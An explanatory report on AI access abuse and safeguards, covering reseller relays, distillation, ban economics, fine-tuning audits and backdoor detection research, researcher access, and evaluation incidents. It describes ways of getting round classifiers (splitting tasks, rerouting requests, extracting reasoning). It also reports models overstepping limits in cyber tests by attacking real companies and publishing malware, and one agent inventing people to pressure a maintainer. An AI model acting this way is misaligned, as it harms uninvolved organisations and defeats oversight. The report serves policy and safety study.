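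The developers then changed the platform to send biology requests straight to more permissive models. They added a test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals. To Anthropic, the change would have looked like an improvement, since there were fewer dangerous requests to block, but the researchers were getting their answers from other models. Claude also continued to help edit the virology project's documents.

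Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names and countries. It says it is still banning accounts connected to the platform as it finds them.

A smaller relay shows how little time an abuser may need. Its single account had a randomly generated email address and served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a full virology grant application in about an hour. The classifier allowed the work because its stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same findings could help someone strengthen one. Anthropic traced the operator's logins to proxies shared with a group of accounts it had already banned. It banned this account too, but the customer already had the finished application.

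### How much access a ban removes

If an abuser's account lasts, say, 14 days before the lab bans it and takes 3 days to replace, the abuser has access for 14 days out of every 17, or 82 percent of the time. In general, the share of time with access is L / (L + R), where L is how long an account lasts and R is how long it takes to replace.

| Account lasts | Replacement takes | Time with access | Accounts used per year |
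|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 days | 82% | 21 |
| 7 days | 3 days | 70% | 37 |
| 14 days | 6 days | 70% | 18 |
| 2 days | 3 days | 40% | 73 |
| 14 days | 21 days | 40% | 10 |

Halving the life of an account reduces the share of time an abuser has access by as much as doubling the replacement time, but the two changes affect the abuser differently. If the lab detects abuse within two days, the abuser has to pay for 73 accounts a year and keeps losing work in progress. If replacement takes three weeks instead, the abuser needs only ten accounts and still gets two uninterrupted weeks with each, enough for a serious hacking campaign. Faster detection is therefore better against projects that need long stretches of work, though neither change does much to stop a customer who needs Claude for only an hour.

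The calculation is also based on one account at a time. With two accounts that the lab bans independently, each lasting 14 days, the abuser has at least one working 97 percent of the time. With ten accounts that each last only two days, the figure is over 99 percent. A relay with thousands of accounts effectively never loses access. Bans reduce how much traffic it can carry, which hinders a company trying to collect millions of answers but barely affects someone who wants a single answer.

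A reserve pool has a similar effect, because it cuts the replacement time to almost nothing. That is roughly what Alibaba had.

### Banning the organisation

Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and ban them all together. In the calculation above, having many accounts protects an abuser only if they are lost at different times, so banning them together removes most of that protection. Knowing who the abuser is also helps when new accounts appear that are used in the same way. In February Anthropic said it had traced accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

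Linking accounts to each other can expose ones that look innocent on their own. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a small Russian team writing software for attack drones, and eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work. If it had banned only the ninth, the team could have continued from any of the others. This method could also wrongly flag people who just share a proxy or an office with an abuser, and Anthropic hasn't published an error rate.

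Attribution is more useful when labs share information, because a user banned by one lab may otherwise just move to another. OpenAI, for example, warned Anthropic about someone who kept returning to OpenAI's services, and the warning led Anthropic to an account producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics.

Anthropic also asks some users to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and bans those who fail. Most customers therefore don't have to show a passport, and the checks should make banned accounts slower to replace, because a relay needs a new verified person for each account it loses. But the group that stole the AI vendor's keys had used automation to pass identity checks at financial exchanges and online marketplaces. In other cases, it got victims to complete genuine checks and captured their verified sessions. Identity checks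 also don't prevent the use of a stolen key, because the key's owner is a real customer who would pass.

Another response is to make access less valuable to distillers. The most useful thing to copy is the reasoning Claude does before it answers. Claude now gives users only a summary of this reasoning, and the full version is encrypted, but Moonshot and DeepSeek still found a way to make Claude reveal it. A common way to extract the reasoning is to alter the earlier parts of the conversation that it depends on. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from doing this.

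Limiting this rule to new accounts avoids breaking older customers' software. The rule still applies to most distillers who return after a ban, since they usually need new accounts. A distiller with a key stolen from an established customer might avoid it, which would make old keys more valuable to thieves.

### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

Microsoft sued resellers of stolen access. In late July 2024, it discovered that people were using its customers' API keys to make prohibited images with the Azure OpenAI Service, which offers OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. Thieves had taken the keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025).

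Microsoft had vetted these customers against its eligibility criteria for the service. It normally stored prompts and images for up to 30 days to detect abuse, but approved customers could switch this off. It could also give trusted customers full control over their content filters. Anyone who stole a key from a customer with these privileges might have gained them too, though Microsoft didn't say this had happened.

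Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. Some members wrote the tools, others adapted them and sold access, and buyers used it for purposes including making sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, and a federal court in Virginia let the company seize a website the group depended on.

In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, living in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It withheld the names of two people it had identified in the United States to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of the group speculated online about who the defendants were, and some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. One message claimed that a single relay had more than 3,500 users. Others in the group's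 channels posted the lawyers' personal details.

A lawsuit is much slower than a ban, and five months passed between the discovery and the first filing. But a ban cancels only a key, while a lawsuit can take away a website and expose the real names of the people behind it, which they can't replace in three days. The threat of a lawsuit is weaker against someone in Iran, whom an American court can hardly reach. No final ruling against the four appears to be public.

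Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* credits the seizure with cutting off the group's revenue but gives no figures. It does report that fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60 percent after Microsoft seized the infrastructure of Storm-1152, a Vietnam-based seller that had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts. If a similar drop in supply made each replacement take two and a half times as long, the abuser in the earlier example would still have access 65 percent of the time, down from 82 percent.

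Sellers also look for new suppliers. The group Fox Tempest got malicious software digitally signed so that it looked legitimate. After Microsoft acted against the group, it tried to move its customers to another signing service, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026). The distributors of pirated iPhone apps had done much the same when Apple revoked their certificates.

### What a request can't show

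These measures matter more because a lab often can't tell from a request whether the person means harm. Distillation, like best-of-N jailbreaking, shows up only across many requests. Anthropic gave the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which is unremarkable until tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

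Splitting a job into pieces has a similar effect. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian spyware developer, but Anthropic found its safeguards less consistent when the developer broke the work into smaller tasks across several sessions. A Russian buyer trying to evade trade controls asked for price quotes and supplier lists, each of which looked ordinary on its own. In Microsoft's case, three of the defendants used stolen access, apparently without making any prohibited images, so a content filter would have had nothing to block.

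In biology, a user's intent may be unclear even from the whole project. Two researchers used Claude for work on toxins that could lead to either medicines or weapons. Anthropic's classifier let most of it through by design, because it is mainly meant to stop novices from making known weapons. One researcher asked Claude to be vague about which substances were involved when writing progress reports. This is suspicious, but the researcher may simply have wanted to protect unpublished work. Anthropic banned both accounts for breaking its rules on location, which is much easier to judge than purpose.

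Anthropic concluded from these cases that "the only safe way" to offer the most advanced help with biology is through trusted-user programs. Its evidence supports the narrower claim that a lab needs to know something about the person and the institution as well as the request. A classifier that blocked the toxin work would also have blocked drug research, and in the platform case the military institute was an important reason to look further.

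Trusted-user programs may not be the only safe approach, because stronger filters can also limit the harm. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu used Claude for weeks from an unsupported region, but classifiers on better models confined the work to some of Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. The researcher got some benefit, but much less than a stronger model would have provided, and Anthropic didn't need to know the researcher's identity to limit it.

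The platform's users seem to have been real scientists with real affiliations, so a check for invented researchers would not have caught them. To keep them out, Anthropic would have had to reject them because of where they worked. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Excluding all such institutions from a program would keep out the worrying projects, but also a larger number of harmless ones.

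Someone with a good record may still have bad intentions. One hacker claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the hacker had also broken into and extorted. A vetting program for security researchers might have counted those rewards in the hacker's favour.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its conclusion. It sells access to its most capable models through programs of this kind, and it wants customers to accept the data retention it considers necessary. Strict vetting reduces its sales, especially if competitors don't follow, which may be why it welcomed similar steps by other labs. This interest is a reason to want outside evidence, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. So far, the case descriptions come only from Anthropic.

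Anthropic reports that it has seen no distillation attempts against its restricted models, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. A plausible reason is that collecting millions of answers takes thousands of accounts, which would be hard to hide in a program with a few hundred known organisations.

But distillers may not have bothered with Mythos because publicly sold models were easier targets. Anthropic could also have missed small attempts, since it learned of the Discord group's use of Mythos Preview from outsiders. And a biology program could fail without mass copying, because one member could pass on a few dangerous answers. If members could also connect through partners with ZDR, the program would leave open the route that the life-sciences platform used after its ban.

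## Fine-tuning services and the models customers change

A fine-tuning customer ends up with a different model from the original, and the provider's safety tests on the original don't cover it. By contrast, someone who uses Claude through a reseller relay still gets a model that Anthropic has tested. Apps can also change after a store approves them, often without the store's knowledge, but a fine-tuning provider makes the change itself, so it knows exactly when to check again.

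### From training file to finished model

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer uploads a file of example prompts, each with the answer the model should give. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50 well-made ones. OpenAI then adjusts an existing model's weights so that its answers resemble those in the examples. This takes minutes or hours, and the customer gets a model ID to use in API requests.

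In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies a grader instead of ready-made answers. The model produces several answers to each prompt, the grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, as OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains. A reviewer who read only the prompts wouldn't know what the customer was rewarding.

One fine-tuning job can produce several models. OpenAI saves a usable copy after each of the last three passes through the training file. Customers can also fine-tune a model they have already fine-tuned, according to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*. Each version needs its own safety test, because one version's good result is weak evidence that the next is safe.

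Studies since 2023 have found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Stanford HAI reported this of GPT-3.5, for example. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) reports that screening the training data doesn't reliably prevent it.

### Four chances to check

Before a fine-tuning job starts, the provider can check who the customer is. This may keep out a banned customer or a shell company, but it doesn't show what an accepted customer will train. Microsoft also separates roles within a customer's organisation, so that a Foundry User can train a model but only an Owner can deploy it. A thief who stole a junior employee's User login could therefore train a model but not deploy it. These roles don't restrain a dishonest customer, however, because the customer assigns them.

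The provider can screen the training data. Microsoft checks it for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the fine-tuning job if it finds too much, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. Screening catches openly harmful material but can't show what a model will learn from the rest.

Testing the finished model checks its behaviour more directly. According to *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on illicit acts, and blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft holds simulated conversations with the model and applies thresholds that customers can't change. Such tests should reveal a general loosening of the model's restraints, even one the customer didn't intend. But they can miss behaviour that appears only in situations the tester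 doesn't try, and none of OpenAI's categories covers, for example, code that secretly sends data to the wrong server.

Both companies tell customers which categories a model failed, and Microsoft doesn't charge for a failed job. This is fair to someone who made an honest mistake, but it also lets an attacker try again for free unless the provider treats repeated failures as a warning. Microsoft doesn't mention on its page whether it does. It keeps only the verdict from its evaluation, which protects customers' privacy but leaves an investigator little evidence of why a harmful model passed.

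Finally, the provider can monitor the model in use. Only this check shows what the customer does with it, but by then the model may already have given harmful answers.

### Auditing the finished model

Egler and colleagues built an AI agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, that audits a fine-tuning job before the customer can use the resulting model. The agent could read the training data, query both the original and the fine-tuned model, and tailor its tests to that data. It gave each job a risk score from 0 to 10.

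The agent audited eight harmful models and five harmless ones, all made through OpenAI's fine-tuning API, 20 times each. With all its tools, it detected the harmful models in 56.2 percent of audits, at a threshold that produced false alarms in 1 percent of audits of the harmless ones. With only a standard set of 330 harmful requests, it detected them in 19.4 percent of audits at the same false-alarm rate. A fixed test is therefore probably a weak defence against someone who has planned for it.

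The 56.2 percent figure is fragile. It was measured at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, which means one false alarm in only 100 audits of harmless models. Without its tool for running code, the agent's detection rate fell to 4.2 percent. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, however, the same tool made almost no difference (60.1 against 59.5 percent), so a few high scores for harmless models evidently caused the drop.

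Even if these rates are accurate, most of the people flagged would be honest, as with Daybreak's identity checks. If one job in 1,000 were malicious, the agent would flag about 18 honest customers for every attacker it caught. If each malicious job independently had a 44 percent chance of passing, an attacker who submitted three would get at least one through 82 percent of the time. To prevent this, the provider would have to suspend accounts after a single alarm.

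Combining audits seems to help. In a test with fewer tools, a second agent that reviewed ten separate audits of each job caught 49.4 percent of the harmful jobs with no false alarms, while a single audit with the same tools caught 5.6 percent.

Some of the false alarms were partly correct, because harmless training had slightly weakened the model's refusals. When a customer did nothing wrong but their model is less safe, it seems fairer for the provider to block the model and help the customer retrain it than to treat the customer as an attacker.

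In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could name a model's hidden behaviour. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to admit it. An agent that could only chat with the model identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The best extra tool, which used another model to write varied prompts, raised this to 58.0 percent.

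The agent had ten guesses in each run, so even these figures are generous. Every model had a hidden behavior, so the study can't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a model without one. Tools for examining the models' internal workings did worse than the best prompting tools, so a provider's access to the weights may help less in an audit than it sounds.

### Comparing it with the original

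A provider also has the original model, so it can look for what fine-tuning changed. Bulut (2026) tried this in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret phrase activates. The backdoor in the main experiment made the model write code that contacted a different web address. A script summarised the change in the weights on one page, and a language model read that page and a short description of the fine-tuning's intended purpose. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models (85 percent) and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2 percent).

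The reviewer needed the description because a company moving to a new web domain might want this change. When the description allowed the change, the reviewer flagged only one of the 47. But Bulut was considering a company checking a model from an outside supplier, and assumed that the description was honest. On a fine-tuning API, the customer who would write the description may be the attacker.

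Bulut's method also found none of 48 backdoors in models trained with LoRA, a technique that takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. Microsoft uses LoRA for its fine-tuning service, so the method as it stands would be of little use there. Comparing the original and changed models' likely outputs on six sample tasks revealed 41 of the 48 backdoors. The models had only 270 million parameters, and Bulut didn't test an attacker who knew about the method.

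*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compared the two models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The method needs only 10 to 30 prompts and no examples of harmful answers. In the main experiment, it detected all the contaminated models, including those with the smallest share of harmful training data, with a false-alarm rate below 2.5 percent.

That ceiling comes from how Parekh set the threshold, and a provider with thousands of different customers might see more false alarms. All the harmful data was bad medical advice, the largest model had about 2 billion parameters, and the method was less accurate on one of the four models. The method looks promising as a cheap first test for deciding which jobs get a full audit.

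### Monitoring its use

Activations can also reveal misuse while a model is running. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on the activations of several fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model than Bulut's or Parekh's. They tested it on seven harmful fine-tuned models, three of which used variants of the attack it had not been trained on. It detected 96.8 to 100 percent of the harmful requests, while a standard content filter caught almost none.

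On models with harmless training, the classifier was right at least 99.6 percent of the time. The tests mixed harmless requests with harmful ones, so this figure doesn't directly give the false-alarm rate, which the researchers describe as low to moderate. They studied only one family of attacks and didn't test attempts to evade the classifier.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) describes a detection method that requires no examples of attacks. The method uses the model's weights to find the internal directions that fine-tuning changed most, learns how strongly ordinary requests activate them, and flags any request outside that range. Across nine sets of backdoored models, it caught 93 to 100 percent of uses of the backdoor and falsely flagged less than 1 percent of ordinary requests.

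Five of those nine sets used LoRA. The models and backdoors differed from Bulut's, but the contrast suggests that a change can be hard to detect in the weights but clear when the model runs. The method was less consistent at recognising questions about topics a model had been trained to forget, catching between 36 and 95 percent of those questions.

A false-alarm rate of "less than 1 percent" could still mean nearly 10,000 false alarms per million requests, so a busy service would need a lower rate. A provider might sensibly use the alarms to choose which models to examine more closely, rather than to block individual requests. Monitoring can't find a backdoor that nobody has used yet, so it can supplement an audit but not replace one.

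### Who can fine-tune what in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. In May 2026 it added a notice to *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) saying that new users could no longer join. On 2 July it shut out organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's published timeline.

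A customer's fine-tuned model lasts only as long as its base model. OpenAI will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January, so a version of GPT-4.1 that a customer trains on the last permitted day may work for only eight days. The timeline doesn't list misuse as a reason for the closure, which shouldn't be read as a safety measure.

Microsoft has also narrowed access, though less drastically. According to a Microsoft post, it restricted training of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to current customers and gave newcomers until 31 March 2026 to sign up. Its list of models in the table below dates from May.

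Google seems to be adding models to the fine-tuning service described in Google Cloud's guide, *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*. StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro*, a summary of Google's documentation, names the models. But in *Allowlist request*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer reported that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wasn't available for fine-tuning and asked Google for individual approval. According to Google's guide, the service offers an automatic evaluation after training that measures how well the model performs its task.

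Anthropic's position is the least clear. Tessl (2026), a software company, reports that businesses can still fine-tune Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service. Anthropic announced this option for Claude 3 Haiku in 2024, and it is unclear whether customers can fine-tune any newer model.

| Service | Models | Who can start a job | Safety checks described |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 models; o4-mini, if not yet retired | Recently active customers | Finished model, 13 categories |
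| Microsoft | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini; GPT-5 in private preview; four open models | Azure customers, with limits on GPT-4o | Training data and finished model |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 2.5 models | Google Cloud customers; some models may need approval | Unclear |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude, version unclear | Business customers | Unclear |

None of the models listed for fine-tuning is its developer's strongest. Customers can get GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 from their developers, but apparently can't fine-tune either through a public service. The published checks are much simpler than the research methods, though the companies may do more than they disclose.

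### What deletion achieves

Stanford HAI warned that fine-tuning APIs bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. But once the provider deletes a hosted fine-tuned model, its ID stops working and the customer has no weights to run elsewhere.

The provider has to delete the model itself, however. On Microsoft's service, removing a deployment takes a model out of use, but the customer can deploy it again. The same is true when Microsoft automatically removes a deployment that nobody has used for 15 days. Customers can also copy saved versions of a model to another Azure subscription. All the copies stay on Microsoft's servers, where the company can delete them, but an investigator has to know to look for them. The customer also keeps the training file and can submit it again from a new account.

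Deletion is much less effective for open models. Microsoft fine-tunes Llama 3.3 for its customers, and Google offers a similar service, described in Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*. Either company can delete the fine-tuned model from its own servers. But anyone who has downloaded the original model can train it again without passing any of the four checks, and anyone who has a copy of the fine-tuned model can keep it, as with leaked weights.

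### The cost of restriction

Some customers depend on models they will soon lose. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a user who creates fictional characters wrote that prompting alone didn't produce a consistent personality, but a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 did. Another user asked in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* whether the money spent on training had been wasted. In *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, a Google customer with a commercial service built on fine-tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro asked whether those versions would stop working when Google retired the original model in October.

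Safety checks can also burden customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a training file as unsafe without explaining why. The same file had worked with GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's moderation model had flagged nothing in it. This is one customer's account, and the moderation model may have missed a problem in the file, but the customer couldn't fix it without knowing what it was.

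Safety researchers lose a way to test a company's own checks, which is harder to replace. Egler and colleagues made all 13 of their test models through OpenAI's service, and a team that had never used it couldn't repeat the study there today. Researchers can work with open models instead, as Youstra and colleagues did, and Sheshadri and colleagues released theirs for others to study. Experiments on open models can show whether a defence works in principle, but not whether a company's own checks catch anything. Testing those checks requires submitting harmful jobs, and a strict provider would block them and perhaps ban the researcher.

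OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new customers, which makes it harder for a banned customer to return with a new account. But the rule grants access based on how recently a customer used the service, which has little to do with risk. An attacker with an old, active account can still train a model, even though the rule excludes new university groups.

Withholding fine-tuning of the strongest models seems reasonable while the best published audit misses more than four in ten harmful jobs. The case is much weaker for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, because someone who wants to misuse a model of that kind can train an open one with no checks. Shutting newcomers out therefore mostly affects people who would have passed the checks.

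## Access for outside researchers and evaluators

Researchers who can no longer fine-tune OpenAI's models can still study them in other ways. AI labs give academics free credits, let some safety researchers use unreleased models, and turn off filters for a few professional testing organisations. The most serious incidents so far have come from these organisations, though nobody involved seems to have acted dishonestly.

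### Free credits for academics

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 in API credits, which expire after 12 months and work only with models that are already public. Applicants need an active affiliation with a university or another research organisation, and nonprofits that do research can also apply. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, reviewers judge whether the proposal is relevant and check that the applicant and institution are legitimate. They review applications only four times a year, so an applicant who just misses a review may wait about four months for the credits.

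The credits stay with the account and institution named in the application. A researcher who moves to another university has to apply again, which is inconvenient but makes the credits harder to sell. On its grants page, OpenAI invites proposals on how people might misuse its API, but it holds researchers to the same usage policies as other customers.

Other programs support science in general. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Academic Researchers offers free access to 100,000 academics, according to R&D World. Anthropic gives API credits through its AI for Science program, mainly for the life sciences. It also offers 10,000 scientists free Claude subscriptions for up to a year. It verifies the principal investigator of each research group, who then adds the rest of the team.

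### Unreleased models and missing filters

OpenAI set up a Red Teaming Network in 2023 for experts in fields such as chemistry, law and cybersecurity. It pays members for the projects they join but often requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

In December 2024 OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for API access to unreleased models, including o3-mini. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) allowed only safety research and forbade sharing access, distilling the models or training another model on their answers. OpenAI could review prompts and answers to enforce the terms, and could end access without notice.

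Labs choose their own professional evaluators. METR, an independent organisation, tests what AI models can do and how they might cause harm. Its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 supported Anthropic's view that the model posed a low risk of automating AI research, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The company Irregular builds cybersecurity exercises for models and helps run them.

Two government institutes also test models before release. The US has CAISI, which evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, and Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in 2023. Both have relied on developers' voluntary cooperation. Anthropic credits the two institutes with materially improving the security of its systems.

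As a trusted testing partner, AISI can turn off a developer's cyber classifiers, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Evaluators need this access to measure what the model itself can do, since an attacker may one day get past the classifiers. It also means they run some of the most capable models with the fewest restrictions, often before anyone knows how those models behave.

### How researchers could abuse their access

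An applicant could invent an affiliation or keep using one after leaving the institution. Anthropic reports fraud in its education and research programs but hasn't described individual cases of this kind. OpenAI checks both the person and the institution, which should stop the simplest impostors but would do less against a real student applying on someone else's behalf.

No public report seems to document anyone reselling research credits. The incentive is weak, because a reseller would wait months for $1,000 of credits and then have to sell them at a discount, while relay operators can get stolen keys much faster. Free team subscriptions are probably more tempting. A dishonest principal investigator could sell seats to strangers, who would look to Anthropic like new members of the research group.

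Access sharing is better documented, but the known cases occurred outside these academic programs. About 20 artists opened Sora to the public, and a contractor's employee helped a private chat group get access to Claude Mythos Preview.

Work outside the approved purpose is the hardest abuse to spot, because a jailbreak researcher's prompts look like an attacker's and honest research often departs from its original proposal. The known cases of scientists using Claude for worrying virology involved relays and fake accounts, so they aren't evidence that members of a research program have used their access this way.

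### The incidents at Irregular

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether anything similar had happened in its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude had entered real systems, belonging to three organisations. Irregular had built the environments used in all six runs.

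Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular that neither had noticed. The prompt didn't limit where Claude could look.

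In four runs, the invented target's name matched a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. In the last run, an unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

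Better vetting wouldn't have prevented any of this, because Irregular was a genuine company doing the job Anthropic had hired it for, and there is no sign that its staff misused their access. The access was risky because the models ran without the classifiers that protect the public versions. Anthropic says those classifiers would have blocked the attacks.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it started the review, and notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed the attacks, the earliest of which dated from April. Hugging Face, by contrast, had noticed an intrusion and contacted the FBI before OpenAI traced the activity to its own testing. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that in both cases the party that caused the incident held the main evidence and reviewed it only after an outside event. Anthropic had the transcripts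 for months before anyone read the ones that showed the attacks.

Anthropic's first review also missed an incident from January that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company found this fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs, in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' alignment, partly because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too much on what Claude wrote. Its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that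 the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing the task.

Both explanations seem right, since a sealed environment would have prevented the break-ins and a more careful model would have stopped. The operational failure matters more for the design of evaluator access. Labs run these tests because they don't yet know how a model will behave, so they can't rely on it to behave well to keep the test safe.

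### New rules for evaluators

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models while it wrote new practices for its partners. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices, and the evaluations had resumed by 31 August.

Tests should run without internet access by default, and evaluators should verify this before each one. Before a test, evaluators should also have the model look for ways out of the environment under close supervision. They should confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model facing an impossible task tends to look for one outside the environment. Prompts should state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts about the environment, which may turn out to be false.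 During the test, an automated monitor should end any run that goes beyond its permitted scope and alert a person.

These rules address the causes of the Irregular incidents fairly directly. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the incidents and found that those designed to block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A different monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

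Anthropic hasn't explained how it will check that partners keep their commitments. The rules may also favour large evaluators, because continuous monitoring and repeated attempts to break the test environment take time and money that a university group may not have. In August Anthropic was still preparing similar practices for partners who use Mythos 5 for other work.

### A second failure, at the UK institute

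AISI also had an incident that month. Unlike Anthropic and Irregular, it had deliberately given the models internet access, so they could download tools and work under realistic conditions. It ran a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and public messages that later agents found and used. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

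AISI's own security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and the institute stopped all the runs within an hour, whereas Irregular's open connection had gone unnoticed for months. But AISI's alert came from general network monitoring, three days after the behaviour began, and the institute acknowledged that monitoring built for the test could have caught it sooner. It now requires a specific reason before giving agents internet access in a test.

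Although AISI was an experienced and well-funded government body, it misjudged how newer models would use an internet connection that it had considered an acceptable risk with older ones. An evaluator's past record may therefore be weak evidence that its environment can contain the next model.

### What labs can do to their testers

Labs can also abuse the arrangement by choosing friendly testers, restricting what they publish or cutting off those who criticise them. OpenAI's early-access terms let it end a researcher's access without notice, even if the researcher has built months of work around the model. The ban on training on a model's answers could also rule out legitimate safety research, such as a study of whether a distilled copy inherits dangerous abilities. The four listed terms don't forbid publication, but OpenAI's general business terms also apply.

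Confidentiality can also help evaluators, because it lets a lab share information with them that it wouldn't publish. Early in 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging people's work. According to METR (2026), Anthropic shared five passages removed from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR thought that publishing the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk. METR's judgment is useful to outsiders, who otherwise couldn't tell whether a redaction hid a trade secret or bad news.

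METR then published its disagreements. It found weak reasoning in several places and thought that Anthropic's tests might have missed misbehaviour because the model could tell it was being tested. METR kept its access, and in September it published the results of its pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic also agreed to let METR investigate the Irregular incidents for at least eight weeks and allowed employees to share confidential information with METR.

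METR is the best-known evaluator of its kind, so Anthropic would have attracted a lot of attention by dropping it, whereas a lab could drop a graduate student without that attention. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have also all asked METR to review their incidents. These reviews therefore depend heavily on one organisation's judgement, and METR needs continued access from the companies it reviews. A lab can get a favourable set of testers without pressuring anyone, just by inviting back those it found easy to work with.

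In late 2023, the artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney's image model could produce close copies of film stills, and the company banned his account. He opened new accounts to continue the work, and Midjourney banned those too. Evading a ban broke Midjourney's rules, but the case shows how a company can use ordinary account enforcement to interrupt research that embarrasses it.

### Safe harbours for independent research

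Southen co-wrote a proposal to prevent this, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024). The paper argued that researchers were avoiding useful safety work because they might lose their accounts or be sued. It described labs' own access programs as a poor substitute for a safe harbor, because the programs were small and the companies decided who got in.

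The proposal combines a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for disclosing flaws. The technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts. Companies could let universities or other independent bodies approve researchers, or could offer a fair appeal to anyone they suspend. More than 100 researchers and others signed an open letter supporting the idea.

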